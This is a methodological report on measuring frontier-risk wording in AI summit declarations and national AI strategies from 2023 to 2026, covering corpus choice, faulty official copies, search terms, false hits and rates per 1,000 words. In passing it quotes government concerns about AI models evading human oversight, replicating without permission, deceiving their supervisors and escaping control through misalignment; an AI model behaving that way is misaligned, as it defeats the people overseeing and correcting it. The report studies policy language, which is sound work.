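# Measuring frontier-risk language in national AI strategies and summit declarations, 2023 to 2026

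## Frontier-risk language and the texts that carry it

Since November 2023, governments have agreed a joint text at each of a series of international summits on artificial intelligence (AI). The first, agreed at Bletchley Park in England, was mostly about the dangers of the most advanced AI models. The fourth, agreed in New Delhi in February 2026, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". In September and November 2026, smaller groups of governments signed two texts that use both words again. Commentators have interpreted these changes in vocabulary as a change of policy. Part of their case is political judgement, but the rest depends on which words appear in which documents and how often, which anyone can check by counting.

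### Three families of wording

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They are called general-purpose because one model can do many tasks, such as writing, programming and translating. In the UK government's text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) applies the term to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and to some narrower systems that could do harm. A model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026, so the same phrase refers to different models in declarations from those two years.

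Frontier-risk language is wording about severe harm from such models, loss of control over them, or testing them for dangerous abilities.

Catastrophic harm is harm that is very large and possibly irreversible, such as mass casualties. The Bletchley signatories wrote of the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Six months later, ministers instead used "severe risks" in the Seoul texts, which the Australian government reprinted as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Their example was a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons.

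Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The phrase appears in the November 2026 text that the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A model is misaligned when it pursues something its makers did not intend. Governments described loss of control well before they used the phrase, writing of "unintended issues of control" at Bletchley and of models that might "evade human oversight" at Seoul.

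Safety testing, or evaluation, means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before or after release. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders asked companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". This family differs a little from the other two because testing is a remedy and they are dangers, so governments can promise tests without naming what they fear the tests will find.

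The everyday words "risk" and "safety" only partly overlap with these families. In the Paris statement of February 2025, published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, governments committed to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity, roughly the reliability of what people read and see. Those risks have little to do with frontier AI in particular.

### Four summits and two calls

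According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Britain convened the first on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, took part with the European Union, and New Zealand joined the summit's declaration a year later. The British government told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, to build public capacity for safety testing and research. Several countries then set up their own. Some have since renamed their institutes, so this report uses "AI safety institute" for any government body that tests AI models and studies their risks.

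South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit, which produced two government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity* (UK government, 2024). France and India co-chaired the third summit, in Paris. Its statement had sixty signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign.

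The number of countries and organisations endorsing the New Delhi declaration depends on the date of the source. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) put it at 88 on 21 February. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from 12 March, has 91. Switzerland is to host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027.

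The two texts of autumn 2026 are not part of this series. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the first (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). France hosted the second, which governments and companies signed together.

| Date | Host or convener | Official English title |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit |
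| 21 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI (leaders) |
| 22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Seoul Ministerial Statement for advancing AI safety, innovation and inclusivity (ministers) |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France and India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 18–19 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi |
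| 21 September 2026 | Finland and Norway | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| 9 November 2026 | France | Paris Call for AI safety and security |

Two texts in this table, issued 21 months apart and with little in common, are named after Paris. This report calls the text of February 2025 the "Paris statement" and the text of November 2026 the "Paris Call". The later text has several titles. In France it is the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and in Canada it is the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch government calls it a "Paris Declaration", which could be mistaken for the February 2025 text. The title also differs by language, with the single word *sécurité* in French where the English has "safety and security".

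### How each kind of text comes about

A leaders' declaration is a joint text in the name of heads of state or government, who mostly don't write it. Officials settle the wording in advance, as EU documents show for the New Delhi declaration. In mid-January 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, circulated a notice that the European Commission intended to enter discussions on a text, listed in the Austrian Parliament's register as *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February national delegations received the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft already marked "revised". Two days later the Council's secretariat issued the next document, listed in the same register as *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). The summit's participants gathered on 19 February. The published declaration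 differs from the 10 February draft only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the blanks for the endorsers' names.

The Paris statement followed much the same course. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) went out to delegations on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, and only one sentence later changed in substance. In the draft, participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the final text they only take note of discussions in international bodies.

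A chair's summary is the host's own document, though it is easy to confuse with a declaration because it comes out of the same meeting and reports what participants agreed. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by Britain alone, and no other government had to accept its wording.

Ministers' statements come from one level below the leaders. At Seoul, the ministers went into far more detail than the leaders had the day before. They discussed thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and models that might copy themselves without human permission. One summit is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, "the Seoul text" is ambiguous, and a count could differ considerably depending on which of the two documents is used.

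In a company pledge, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, AI developers state what they will do. The leaders at Seoul took note of those commitments in their declaration but did not adopt them as their own. The New Delhi summit also had a company pledge, called the "frontier AI commitments". TIME reported in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that this pledge made no overt mention of the earlier summits' attempts to coordinate government action on AI risks, so readers cannot infer a text's contents from the word "frontier" in its title. The Paris Call contains undertakings for both governments and developers.

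A national strategy is a government's published plan for AI, as distinct from a law, a speech or a press release. Ministries may disagree over the draft, but no foreign government has a say in it, so the tone can be blunt. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a line from the White House's AI Action Plan: "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Some 90 governments and organisations would probably not agree to sign that wording.

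Dozens of governments with different interests have to accept every sentence of a summit declaration, and each can object to a word or decline to sign, so the final text contains only what no signatory minds enough to refuse. Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, in which the signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" schemes they describe as voluntary. In the same week the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", a remark that Dawn reported alongside the endorsement. Evidently the United States could sign the joint text without giving up a position it stated much more sharply on its own.

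A missing word is weaker evidence in a joint text than in a national one. If a government leaves "catastrophic" out of its own strategy, it made that choice, whatever its reasons. If the word is missing from a joint declaration, most signatories may have lost interest, one may have objected and the rest given way, or the host may never have put it in the first draft. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's briefing, mentions one such case, in which a proposed "AI Safety Commons" changed its name before the New Delhi summit, where the signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons". The published declaration doesn't show who wanted the change.

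Unlike the other texts, the September call was published in its final form with its first signatories, and stayed open for other leaders to endorse. A government that disliked the wording could decline to sign, which leaves the wording stronger and the group of signatories smaller.

### The claim of a retreat

The claim to test is that governments dropped frontier risk after 2023. Versions of it became common after the Paris summit. Mark Scott, in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), argued that attention had shifted from safety to competition. His evidence was mostly speeches and spending announcements, and he acknowledged that the final communiqué still included safety. RUSI, a British defence think tank, described the leaked statement as "a vague, fluffy document" in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. A commentary on eTrade for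 all announced the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative", but also credited the Paris statement with reinforcing concern about short-term risks, such as those to jobs and consumers. This claim is narrower than Scott's and perhaps more accurate.

Kraus made the broadest case in August 2025. He began by noting that the word "safety" never appears in that year's Statement on AI for Prosperity from the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. He then reviewed earlier G7 documents, NATO plans, stalled legislation and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes. He also listed much safety work that was still under way, but judged it to be "increasingly the exception rather than the norm". The G7 statement is a single document outside the summit series, and his case relies mostly on the other evidence.

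After the New Delhi summit, the argument relied more on vocabulary. Anda Bologa, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), contrasted the Bletchley declaration, which repeats "risk" and "safety", with the Delhi declaration, which uses neither word. She is right about both, but she misquoted the Delhi text as mentioning that "potential security aspects remain important". In the original, it is "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" that "remains important", a noticeably weaker thing to agree on. The error works against her own argument, but it shows that small changes in wording matter when the evidence is only a few words.

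Brookings used the same section of the declaration to make the opposite point. Its commentators agreed that the summits had moved from safety towards spreading the technology, but held that safety "still played a part", citing the phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". The choice between Bologa's reading and Brookings's depends largely on whether "secure" is taken to mean "safe", and neither piece gives a rule for deciding that.

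### What a measurement would add

Measurement requires writing down a rule first, then applying it to every document, including the awkward ones. The simplest rule would classify any text without the word "safety" as a retreat. Under that rule, the New Delhi text is a retreat, but the Paris statement is not, because it contains "safety" several times, once in the name of the Bletchley summit. Yet several of these commentators thought the retreat had happened in Paris. If they are right, the rule is too crude, and a better one has to cover the three families of wording and what the signatories were using the words to do.

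Quotations also leave it unclear when frontier-risk language declined. Bologa described a gradual shift that began at Seoul, where in her account the discussion moved beyond the frontier laboratories. Yet the Seoul ministers wrote about biological weapons and models evading oversight in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. Measuring occurrences per 1,000 words at each summit would show whether the language declined from one summit to the next or held steady through Seoul and then declined. It would also allow a fair comparison between the ministers' long statement and the September call, which fits on a page.

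The claim is also about governments, and the group of signatories changed between the two texts. Eleven signatories agreed the Seoul leaders' declaration and the embassy's list for New Delhi has 89, so the rate of frontier-risk language could be lower in the second text even if none of the original eleven changed its position. Checking whether any of them did requires comparing the same governments across texts and then reading each one's domestic documents.

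## Choosing which documents to count

A corpus is the set of documents included in a count. For the AI summits, the choice of corpus can determine the result. The UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration contains "risk" 18 times. For the Seoul summit, six months later, the figure is 4, 22 or 49, depending on which of the summit's texts are included.

The selection rules should be written down before the counting starts, because anyone who already knows those figures also knows which selection gives which answer. There are five steps: list every text that came out of a summit, decide which of them to count, choose one version of each, remove whatever isn't agreed wording, and record every decision. The counts in this section include longer forms such as "risks" and "risk-based", and exclude titles and headings.

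### Listing what each summit issued

The list should be longer than the corpus, because researchers can only explain leaving out a text if they knew about it. Later declarations are a good place to find texts, since they often cite earlier companions. For instance, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) refers to a chair's statement on safety testing from the Bletchley leaders' session, which the Bletchley Declaration doesn't mention. Bletchley therefore has at least three texts: the declaration, the chair's statement and the chair's summary.

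The Paris summit also has a companion document, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of France's foreign ministry issued it after co-chairing a working group of 29 states and 23 other organisations for seven months. It reports the group's effort to map what AI governance covers and what it still needs. The 29 states did not sign it.

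The New Delhi summit's documents are the hardest to list. In the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, the declaration names six further documents (a charter, a guidance note, two sets of principles and two playbooks) and four platforms or networks. The guidance note belongs to the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools and benchmarks, and is a likely place for any wording about safety testing that survived in the New Delhi package. Finding such wording there would leave the declaration's count unchanged, but it would change the conclusion from "governments dropped the subject" to "governments kept it out of the text that everyone endorsed".

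The obvious criterion is whether governments agreed the wording, since the claim being tested is about governments. This excludes a chair's summary, a statement by two officials and a pledge by companies. It leaves one text each for Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, but three for Seoul.

### Seoul's five texts

At the Seoul summit, leaders issued a declaration with an annex, the statement of intent on safety science, and ministers issued a longer statement. Companies made two pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and a broader one that is easy to miss, which is preserved in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024).

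| Seoul text | Who agreed it | "risk" | "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU | 4 | 8 |
| Annex to the declaration | The same | 1 | 14 |
| Ministers' statement | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 20 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies at first | 19 | 5 |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 14 companies at first | 3 | 8 |

The count of "risk" falls from 18 to 4 if the leaders' declaration represents Seoul, but rises to 22 if the ministers' statement does. Two of the four uses in the declaration are in the phrase "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation. The ministers' statement is longer, at roughly 1,700 words to the declaration's 680, but length explains only part of the gap, because at the declaration's rate the statement would contain the word about ten times.

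Either text is a reasonable choice. The leaders' declaration has the most senior signatories, and choosing by seniority is a simple rule that leaves no room for discretion. The ministers' statement keeps the group of countries steadier, since 25 of the 28 Bletchley countries joined it, compared with 10 for the leaders' declaration.

The two sessions also seem to have divided the work. In their statement, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also published, ministers say they are turning the priorities of the summit's first day into "actionable items". The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presents the ministers' statement as the one in which 27 nations agreed to work on severe risks. Leaving out the ministers' statement removes most of what governments said at Seoul about frontier AI, so it is probably the best choice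 for anyone who can count only one text.

Instead of choosing between the two Seoul texts, a researcher can give each its own row and accept only conclusions that hold whichever row represents Seoul. This rules out both "governments began dropping the word 'risk' at Seoul" and "governments used it more at Seoul". The conclusion that New Delhi's declaration has fewer hits than either Seoul text still holds, because New Delhi's has none.

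The Australian government says leaders agreed to the declaration and the annex together, which is a good reason to include the annex. Including it raises the count for "risk" only from 4 to 5, but raises "safety" from 8 to 22, mostly because of phrases about safety research and safety institutes. Giving the annex a separate row avoids an undisclosed combined count, which could make leaders appear nearly three times as interested in safety.

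### Company pledges

The frontier pledges from Seoul and New Delhi have similar names but little else in common. According to the UK government's summary, each company at Seoul promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models. The framework would set out the level at which severe risks became intolerable and how the company would stay below it. In the most extreme case, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to have testers attack their models to find faults, which is called red-teaming, and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft.

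The Seoul AI Business Pledge is more general. Its signatories committed to safety research and internal risk management, but also to working with small firms, training people and labelling AI-generated content.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments cover different subjects. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in languages and cultural settings that current tests cover poorly. *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, names eleven participating firms. Seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had also signed the frontier pledge at Seoul.

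Counting the frontier pledges adds 19 hits for "risk" to Seoul and few or none to New Delhi, which makes the decline between the two summits look much steeper. This reflects a real difference in what the same seven companies were willing to sign. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that delegates had discussed loss of control and other dangers "in the corridors" at New Delhi, but that these dangers never reached the official outcome. Still, signing a new pledge doesn't cancel an old one, and a word count can't show whether the companies kept the old one.

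The one occurrence of "risks" in connection with the New Delhi pledge comes from a description of the pledge by India's technology ministry. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* quotes the ministry as saying that data on usage would help governments in "mitigating risks associated with technological change". The occurrence counts only if the same words appear in the text that the companies endorsed.

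"Evaluation" is a bigger source of false matches. Any sensible list of search terms includes the word, and IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives the title of the second commitment as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". These evaluations mainly check whether a model works as well in Tagalog as in English. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, want some of them to test safety in local settings, such as health advice, so there is some overlap with frontier risk. But testing whether a chatbot understands a question about tuberculosis is very different from testing whether it can help someone build a weapon.

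Company pledges are better kept in a separate list, where they can be compared with each other. Host governments announced them, and the Seoul leaders noted one in their declaration, which is a reason to include them. But no government undertook to do what the pledges describe, and including them would leave a gap at the start of the series, because Bletchley had no joint pledge. The nearest equivalent is a request in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) for companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and those that did each used their own wording.

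The Paris Call of November 2026 doesn't fit this rule neatly because governments and companies signed the same text. Removing the developers' undertakings would delete wording that governments also signed, so the whole text should be counted, with a note in the record.

### Faults in official copies

Counting requires an accurate copy of the chosen text, which government websites don't always provide. In the Australian government's copy of the Seoul leaders' declaration, many instances of "AI" are spelled with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. The two spellings look the same in most typefaces, but a computer treats them as different words. A literal search for "AI safety" finds seven instances in the UK government's copy but only one in the Australian copy, in the name of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

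The ministers' statement on the same Australian web page doesn't have this fault, so a search finds all nine instances. Someone comparing the two Seoul texts from that page would therefore report one instance against nine, when the true figures are seven and nine, and might well draw conclusions from the exaggerated difference.

Comparing two copies usually exposes such errors, but only if the copies are independent. The Japanese foreign ministry's copy has the same small L, although its second paragraph has "on November 2023" where the British copy has "in November 2023". Both ministries were probably working from one faulty file, so their agreement on the small L proves very little.

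Other errors come from converting files. The Japanese copy breaks lines in the middle of phrases, and one break in the annex separates "AI" from "Safety Summit". The Australian copy runs two words together as "governmentbacked". In the business pledge, "The World and Japan" Database has "andevaluate", so a whole-word search for "evaluate" misses a promise to evaluate risks, which is the kind of sentence the search is meant to find.

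Most of these faults are easy to repair. A short program can change the misread "Al" to "AI" wherever it appears as a separate word, join broken lines and flag any word that isn't in a dictionary. A person should then check the result against a second copy, which takes a few minutes for texts this short.

A count of zero needs an extra check, because a search returns zero both when the word is absent and when the file is broken. One check is to search for a word known to be in the document. The New Delhi declaration contains "security" twice, so a search that finds neither instance has failed. The Council of the EU's draft of 10 February 2026 is a useful second copy, and it also contains neither "risk" nor "safety".

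Copies on unofficial sites need the same caution. *New voluntary commitments*, a copy of the Seoul frontier pledge on the discussion site Effective Altruism Forum, lists 15 companies and omits Google, one of the original 16.

### Later edits

Official pages also change after publication. The British government updated its Bletchley page on 13 February 2025, and the page now records that New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. That line contains no search term, so the counts stay the same, but the membership grows by one country. New Zealand's name is in a sentence below the list of countries, so a program that reads only the list will miss it.

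The Seoul frontier pledge has grown similarly. Officials added organisations on 7 February 2025, according to the update note on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories. Cisco joined the business pledge in August 2024.

India's case is more awkward because the press release kept its original date after it was edited. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* reported that the Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, edited its release of 21 February 2026 to show later endorsements. Two people could cite the same release, with the same date and release number, and give different totals for endorsements depending on when they read it.

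Saving a copy of every page on the day it is read, and recording the date, solves this problem. Wording should come from the final published text. Drafts are evidence about the negotiation, but mixing them with final texts in one series would count sentences that governments later removed, as they did with one in the Paris statement.

### What to strip, and what to write down

The count should exclude titles, because they often include the summit's name, which the host usually chose. Bletchley's title contains "AI Safety Summit" and New Delhi's contains "AI Impact Summit". The count should also exclude headings, because they aren't sentences and can't later be coded as promises or descriptions. This removes one "safety" from the count for the ministers' statement. Web-page text that isn't part of the document should be excluded too, including the British government's banner about which administration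 published the page.

Lists of signatories add words without adding meaning, so leaving 89 names at the bottom of a short declaration lowers its rate of hits per 1,000 words. The Seoul texts name their signatories in the opening sentence instead, so a rule that deletes only closing lists treats Seoul differently from New Delhi. Deleting the names from the opening sentence as well shortens the Seoul leaders' declaration by about 4 per cent. That is too little to change any conclusion, but a stated rule should apply to every text.

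Footnotes are harder to handle because copies of the same document can differ. The Council of the EU's draft of the Paris statement has a footnote limiting the text to civil uses of AI, but the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada has no footnotes. The Canadian page also restarts its paragraph numbers partway through, so "paragraph 2" could mean either of two passages. Where copies differ, whoever is counting should choose one, keep any footnote in a separate file, and cite passages by their opening words.

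All of this belongs in a log that records, for each text, its title and date, who agreed to it, where and when the copy was obtained, what the counter removed, how many words remain, and why the text is included or excluded. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, includes some of these details. The archive gives the date it collected the text, 22 September 2024, so a reader can see why the copy lists 16 companies and not 20. It also warns that the copy is unofficial and may lack footnotes and tables.

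### Pairing national strategies

Summit texts come as a series, with roughly the same kind of document each time. National documents don't. A government may publish a strategy one year, a law the next and a set of guidelines after that, and each kind has its own habits of vocabulary. To measure change, the counter has to pair an earlier document with a later one that was doing the same job. Five rules cover most cases:

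1. Pair documents of the same kind: a plan with a plan, an order with an order.
2. Match the level of the author. A cabinet's strategy and a single ministry's paper are not a pair.
3. Match the scope. A plan for the whole economy needs a partner that covers more than research or defence.
4. Use full texts on both sides, never a full text against a summary or a press release.
5. Choose by date and not by content, for example the last strategy before the Bletchley summit and the latest one since.

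If no partner meets the rules, the document stays unpaired. It can still show how a government wrote about AI that year, but not that the government's wording changed.

The United States shows why the first rule matters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, is better compared with the AI order President Trump signed in January 2025 than with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, although Trump's order is much shorter than Biden's. An executive order instructs federal agencies, so one about safety has to name repeatedly the risks and tests each agency must deal with. The Action Plan is largely a programme for building up an industry, so most of it would be about something else whoever had written it. If "safety" is rarer in the plan than in Biden's order, some of the drop reflects the change of president and some reflects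 the different kind of document, and comparing the two documents can't separate these effects.

India's case suggests how large the effect of document type can be when the government stays the same. India hosted the New Delhi summit and endorsed a declaration that contains neither "risk" nor "safety". Yet the Press Information Bureau describes domestic guidelines that address "the risks [AI] may pose to individuals and society" and establish an AI Safety Institute. Reading the two documents as a sequence would make India seem to have either abandoned safety or discovered it, depending on the order, but neither happened. The guidelines are domestic guidance, while the declaration is a text that dozens of governments had to accept. Under the fourth rule, the bureau's description is also only a stand-in for the guidelines.

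## Search terms, false hits and rates

"Risk" and "safety" are counted separately, and severe harm, loss of control and safety testing each need their own list of search terms.

### Three lists

A useful list of search terms includes both stems and phrases. A stem is the part of a word that stays the same, marked here with an asterisk, so "catastroph*" finds both "catastrophic" and "catastrophe". *Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (2025), a study of Brazilian audit reports, used stems such as "fraud" and, for ideas that no single word expresses, short phrases such as "ghost firms". The list came from reading hundreds of the reports.

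The lists below come from reading the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement in the same way. They also include a few terms, such as "irreversible", that appear in neither text but could well appear in others. The hits exclude treaty names.

| Family | Search terms | Bletchley hits | Seoul ministers' hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | catastroph*, severe, existential, irreversible, mass casualt*, biological weapon*, chemical weapon* | 1 | 9 |
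| Loss of control | loss of control, issues of control, alignment (and misalignment), evad*, replicat* | 3 | 3 |
| Safety testing | testing, evaluat*, red-team* | 4 | 4 |

The weapons terms show how literal a search is. The ministers warn about "chemical or biological weapons", which "biological weapon*" matches but "chemical weapon*" misses because "or biological" splits the phrase. The only match for "chemical weapon*" is a passing mention of the Chemical Weapons Convention. At Bletchley the signatories were "especially concerned" about risks in biotechnology, probably meaning much the same danger, but no term on the list matches that sentence.

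A search for "loss of control" alone finds nothing in the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul ministerial statement, although both deal with the subject. The UK government's copy of the Bletchley Declaration uses "issues of control" twice and "alignment with human intent" once, while the Seoul statement mentions evading oversight and replication. "Oversight" is a poor search term because the Bletchley Declaration also lists it as a general principle, next to fairness and privacy. A search for "decept*" finds "deceptive content", meaning fake material, in the Bletchley Declaration, but in the Seoul statement it finds a reference to models that deceive the people supervising them.

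The safety-testing list misses a passage in which the ministers discuss "defining and measuring" dangerous capabilities, because the passage describes testing without using the word. Adding "assess*" would find three more hits at Seoul and none at Bletchley. These lists leave the term out as borderline because one of the three hits concerns "adverse impacts" in general.

Fifteen terms is a short list for this field. According to *A New Semisupervised Technique for Polarity Analysis using Masked Language Models* (2026), a word list needs hundreds or thousands of entries, and a list that is too short underestimates how much a document deals with its subject. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (2020), a study of newspaper coverage of economic policy, also warns that small lists miss relevant articles, and tries using software to add the five words used most similarly to each keyword. The problem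 matters much more for national strategies, some of which are far longer, than for summit texts, which a person can read in full to find whatever the search missed.

Another problem is that the lists came from the Bletchley and Seoul texts, so they fit those texts well. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) states that anyone who revises a word list using a set of articles needs to test it on a fresh set, or the list will look better than it is. The Paris Call of November 2026 is a partial test. The list finds both "misalignment" and "loss of control", which appear in a single phrase. If a later text shows that a term is missing, the counter should add it and recount every text.

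### From "catastrophic" to "severe"

The word "catastrophic" appears once in the Bletchley Declaration and never in the Seoul ministers' statement. The ministers used "severe", which is not in the Bletchley Declaration, eight times: six times in "severe risks" and twice for thresholds at which risks "would be severe". Counting only "catastrophic" would therefore show a decline between the two summits, although the ministers were more specific about what could go wrong.

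"Catastrophic" and "severe" belong in one family of search terms, with separate counts for each so that readers who disagree can recalculate the total. The companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments, published the day before the ministers' statement, also used "severe risks" together with thresholds. This suggests that "severe" had become the working term for risks that developers were supposed to measure, which explains the change from "catastrophic" better than a softening of tone does. But "catastrophic" implies a very large scale and "severe" doesn't, and diplomats choose adjectives carefully, so the word may have been changed to reach agreement. It's hard to be sure without the drafts.

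### False hits

A false hit is a match for a search term that has nothing to do with what the counter is measuring. The ministers' statement, in the copy from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, has several. Three are in one sentence about using AI for "strengthening social safety nets" and for "ensuring safety from various risks including disasters and accidents". "Safety" in the first phrase is a false hit because safety nets are welfare payments. "Safety" and "risks" in the second are false hits because the phrase is about using AI to protect people from dangers that don't come from AI.

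These rules deal with most cases:

- **Fixed phrases.** Delete "safety net" and "safety nets" before counting.
- **AI as the remedy.** Exclude a hit if the danger comes from something other than AI. A program can't apply this rule reliably, so a person has to read the sentence.
- **"Risk-based".** Exclude the hyphenated word, a regulatory term.
- **Names.** Replace the titles of summits, reports, treaties and organisations with a placeholder, so that they still count towards the length but can't produce hits.

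A search that excludes "risk-based" from the count of "risk" needs to match the hyphen. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "categorisations of risk based on national circumstances", which is about risk itself, and a search that ignores punctuation would wrongly exclude it. The rule does drop one relevant use, because the only hyphenated "risk-based" in the Bletchley Declaration is in the agenda for frontier AI, where the signatories say their policies should "ensure safety in light of such risks". This has little effect on the count because the neighbouring words are still included.

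The rule on names affects almost every text after Bletchley, because later signatories cite earlier summits. The ministers mention the AI Safety Summit once and the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI twice. The February 2025 Paris statement, which the Digital Watch Observatory reprinted as *AI Action Summit* (2025), also names the Bletchley summit. One sentence in the Élysée's English version of the Paris Call cites the "Frontier Safety Commitments", the UN Security Council and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Without the rule, a summit series would seem increasingly concerned with safety just because its later texts name earlier summits and documents.

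Renamed institutions need the same treatment. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so mentions of it in later British strategies no longer count as "safety" hits.

Together, these rules remove five of the 20 "safety" hits in the ministers' statement. In another hit, the ministers want AI to reduce the burden on employees "while protecting rights and safety", which could mean safety from AI or ordinary safety at work. Because the meaning is unclear, the hit stays in the count, with a note in the log.

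"Secure" should be counted separately from the "safety" terms. A search for "safe" misses the main phrase of the New Delhi declaration, which AFP quoted in its headline, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). But commentators disagree about whether "secure" means "safe", and including it in the "safety" count would assume that it does. Searching for "security" also brings false hits. At Bletchley its only use as a separate word is in "food security", and at Seoul two of its six uses are in "UN Security Council" and "food and energy security".

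### From hits to rates

A longer text has more room for any word, so comparing texts requires a rate:

**rate = 1,000 × hits ÷ words**

The Bletchley Declaration has 1,135 words, excluding the title and the closing list of countries, and contains "risk" 18 times. Its rate is 1,000 × 18 ÷ 1,135, or 15.9 hits per 1,000 words. The ministers' statement has 1,771 words without its title and headings, and 1,712 after removing the opening list of ministers, as the rule on signatories requires. It has 22 hits, four more than the declaration, but its rate is 1,000 × 22 ÷ 1,712, or 12.9, which is about a fifth lower.

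A text's length depends on which parts are counted. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) put the declaration at about 1,300 words, which probably includes the title and the list of countries. Using that count would lower the Bletchley rate to 13.8, and counting the ministers' names would lower the Seoul rate to 12.4. The rate would still fall from Bletchley to Seoul, but by less.

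| What is counted | Bletchley hits | Bletchley rate | Seoul ministers' hits | Seoul ministers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk", all hits | 18 | 15.9 | 22 | 12.9 |
| "Risk", false hits removed | 17 | 15.0 | 21 | 12.3 |
| "Safety", all hits | 12 | 10.6 | 20 | 11.7 |
| "Safety", false hits removed | 11 | 9.7 | 15 | 8.8 |
| Severe harm | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 5.3 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.8 |
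| Safety testing | 4 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Three families together | 8 | 7.0 | 16 | 9.3 |

The ministers' text has a lower rate for "risk" than the Bletchley Declaration but says more about severe harm, with a higher combined rate for the three families. That higher rate depends entirely on "severe", which accounts for half of the ministers' 16 hits. Without it, their combined rate would be 4.7, well below Bletchley's.

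Other results change just as easily depending on which terms and hits are counted. The rate for "safety" rises if every hit counts and falls if false hits are removed. Adding "assess*" to the testing list would raise the ministers' rate from 2.3 to 4.1, putting it above Bletchley's. These differences are too small to support a conclusion in either direction.

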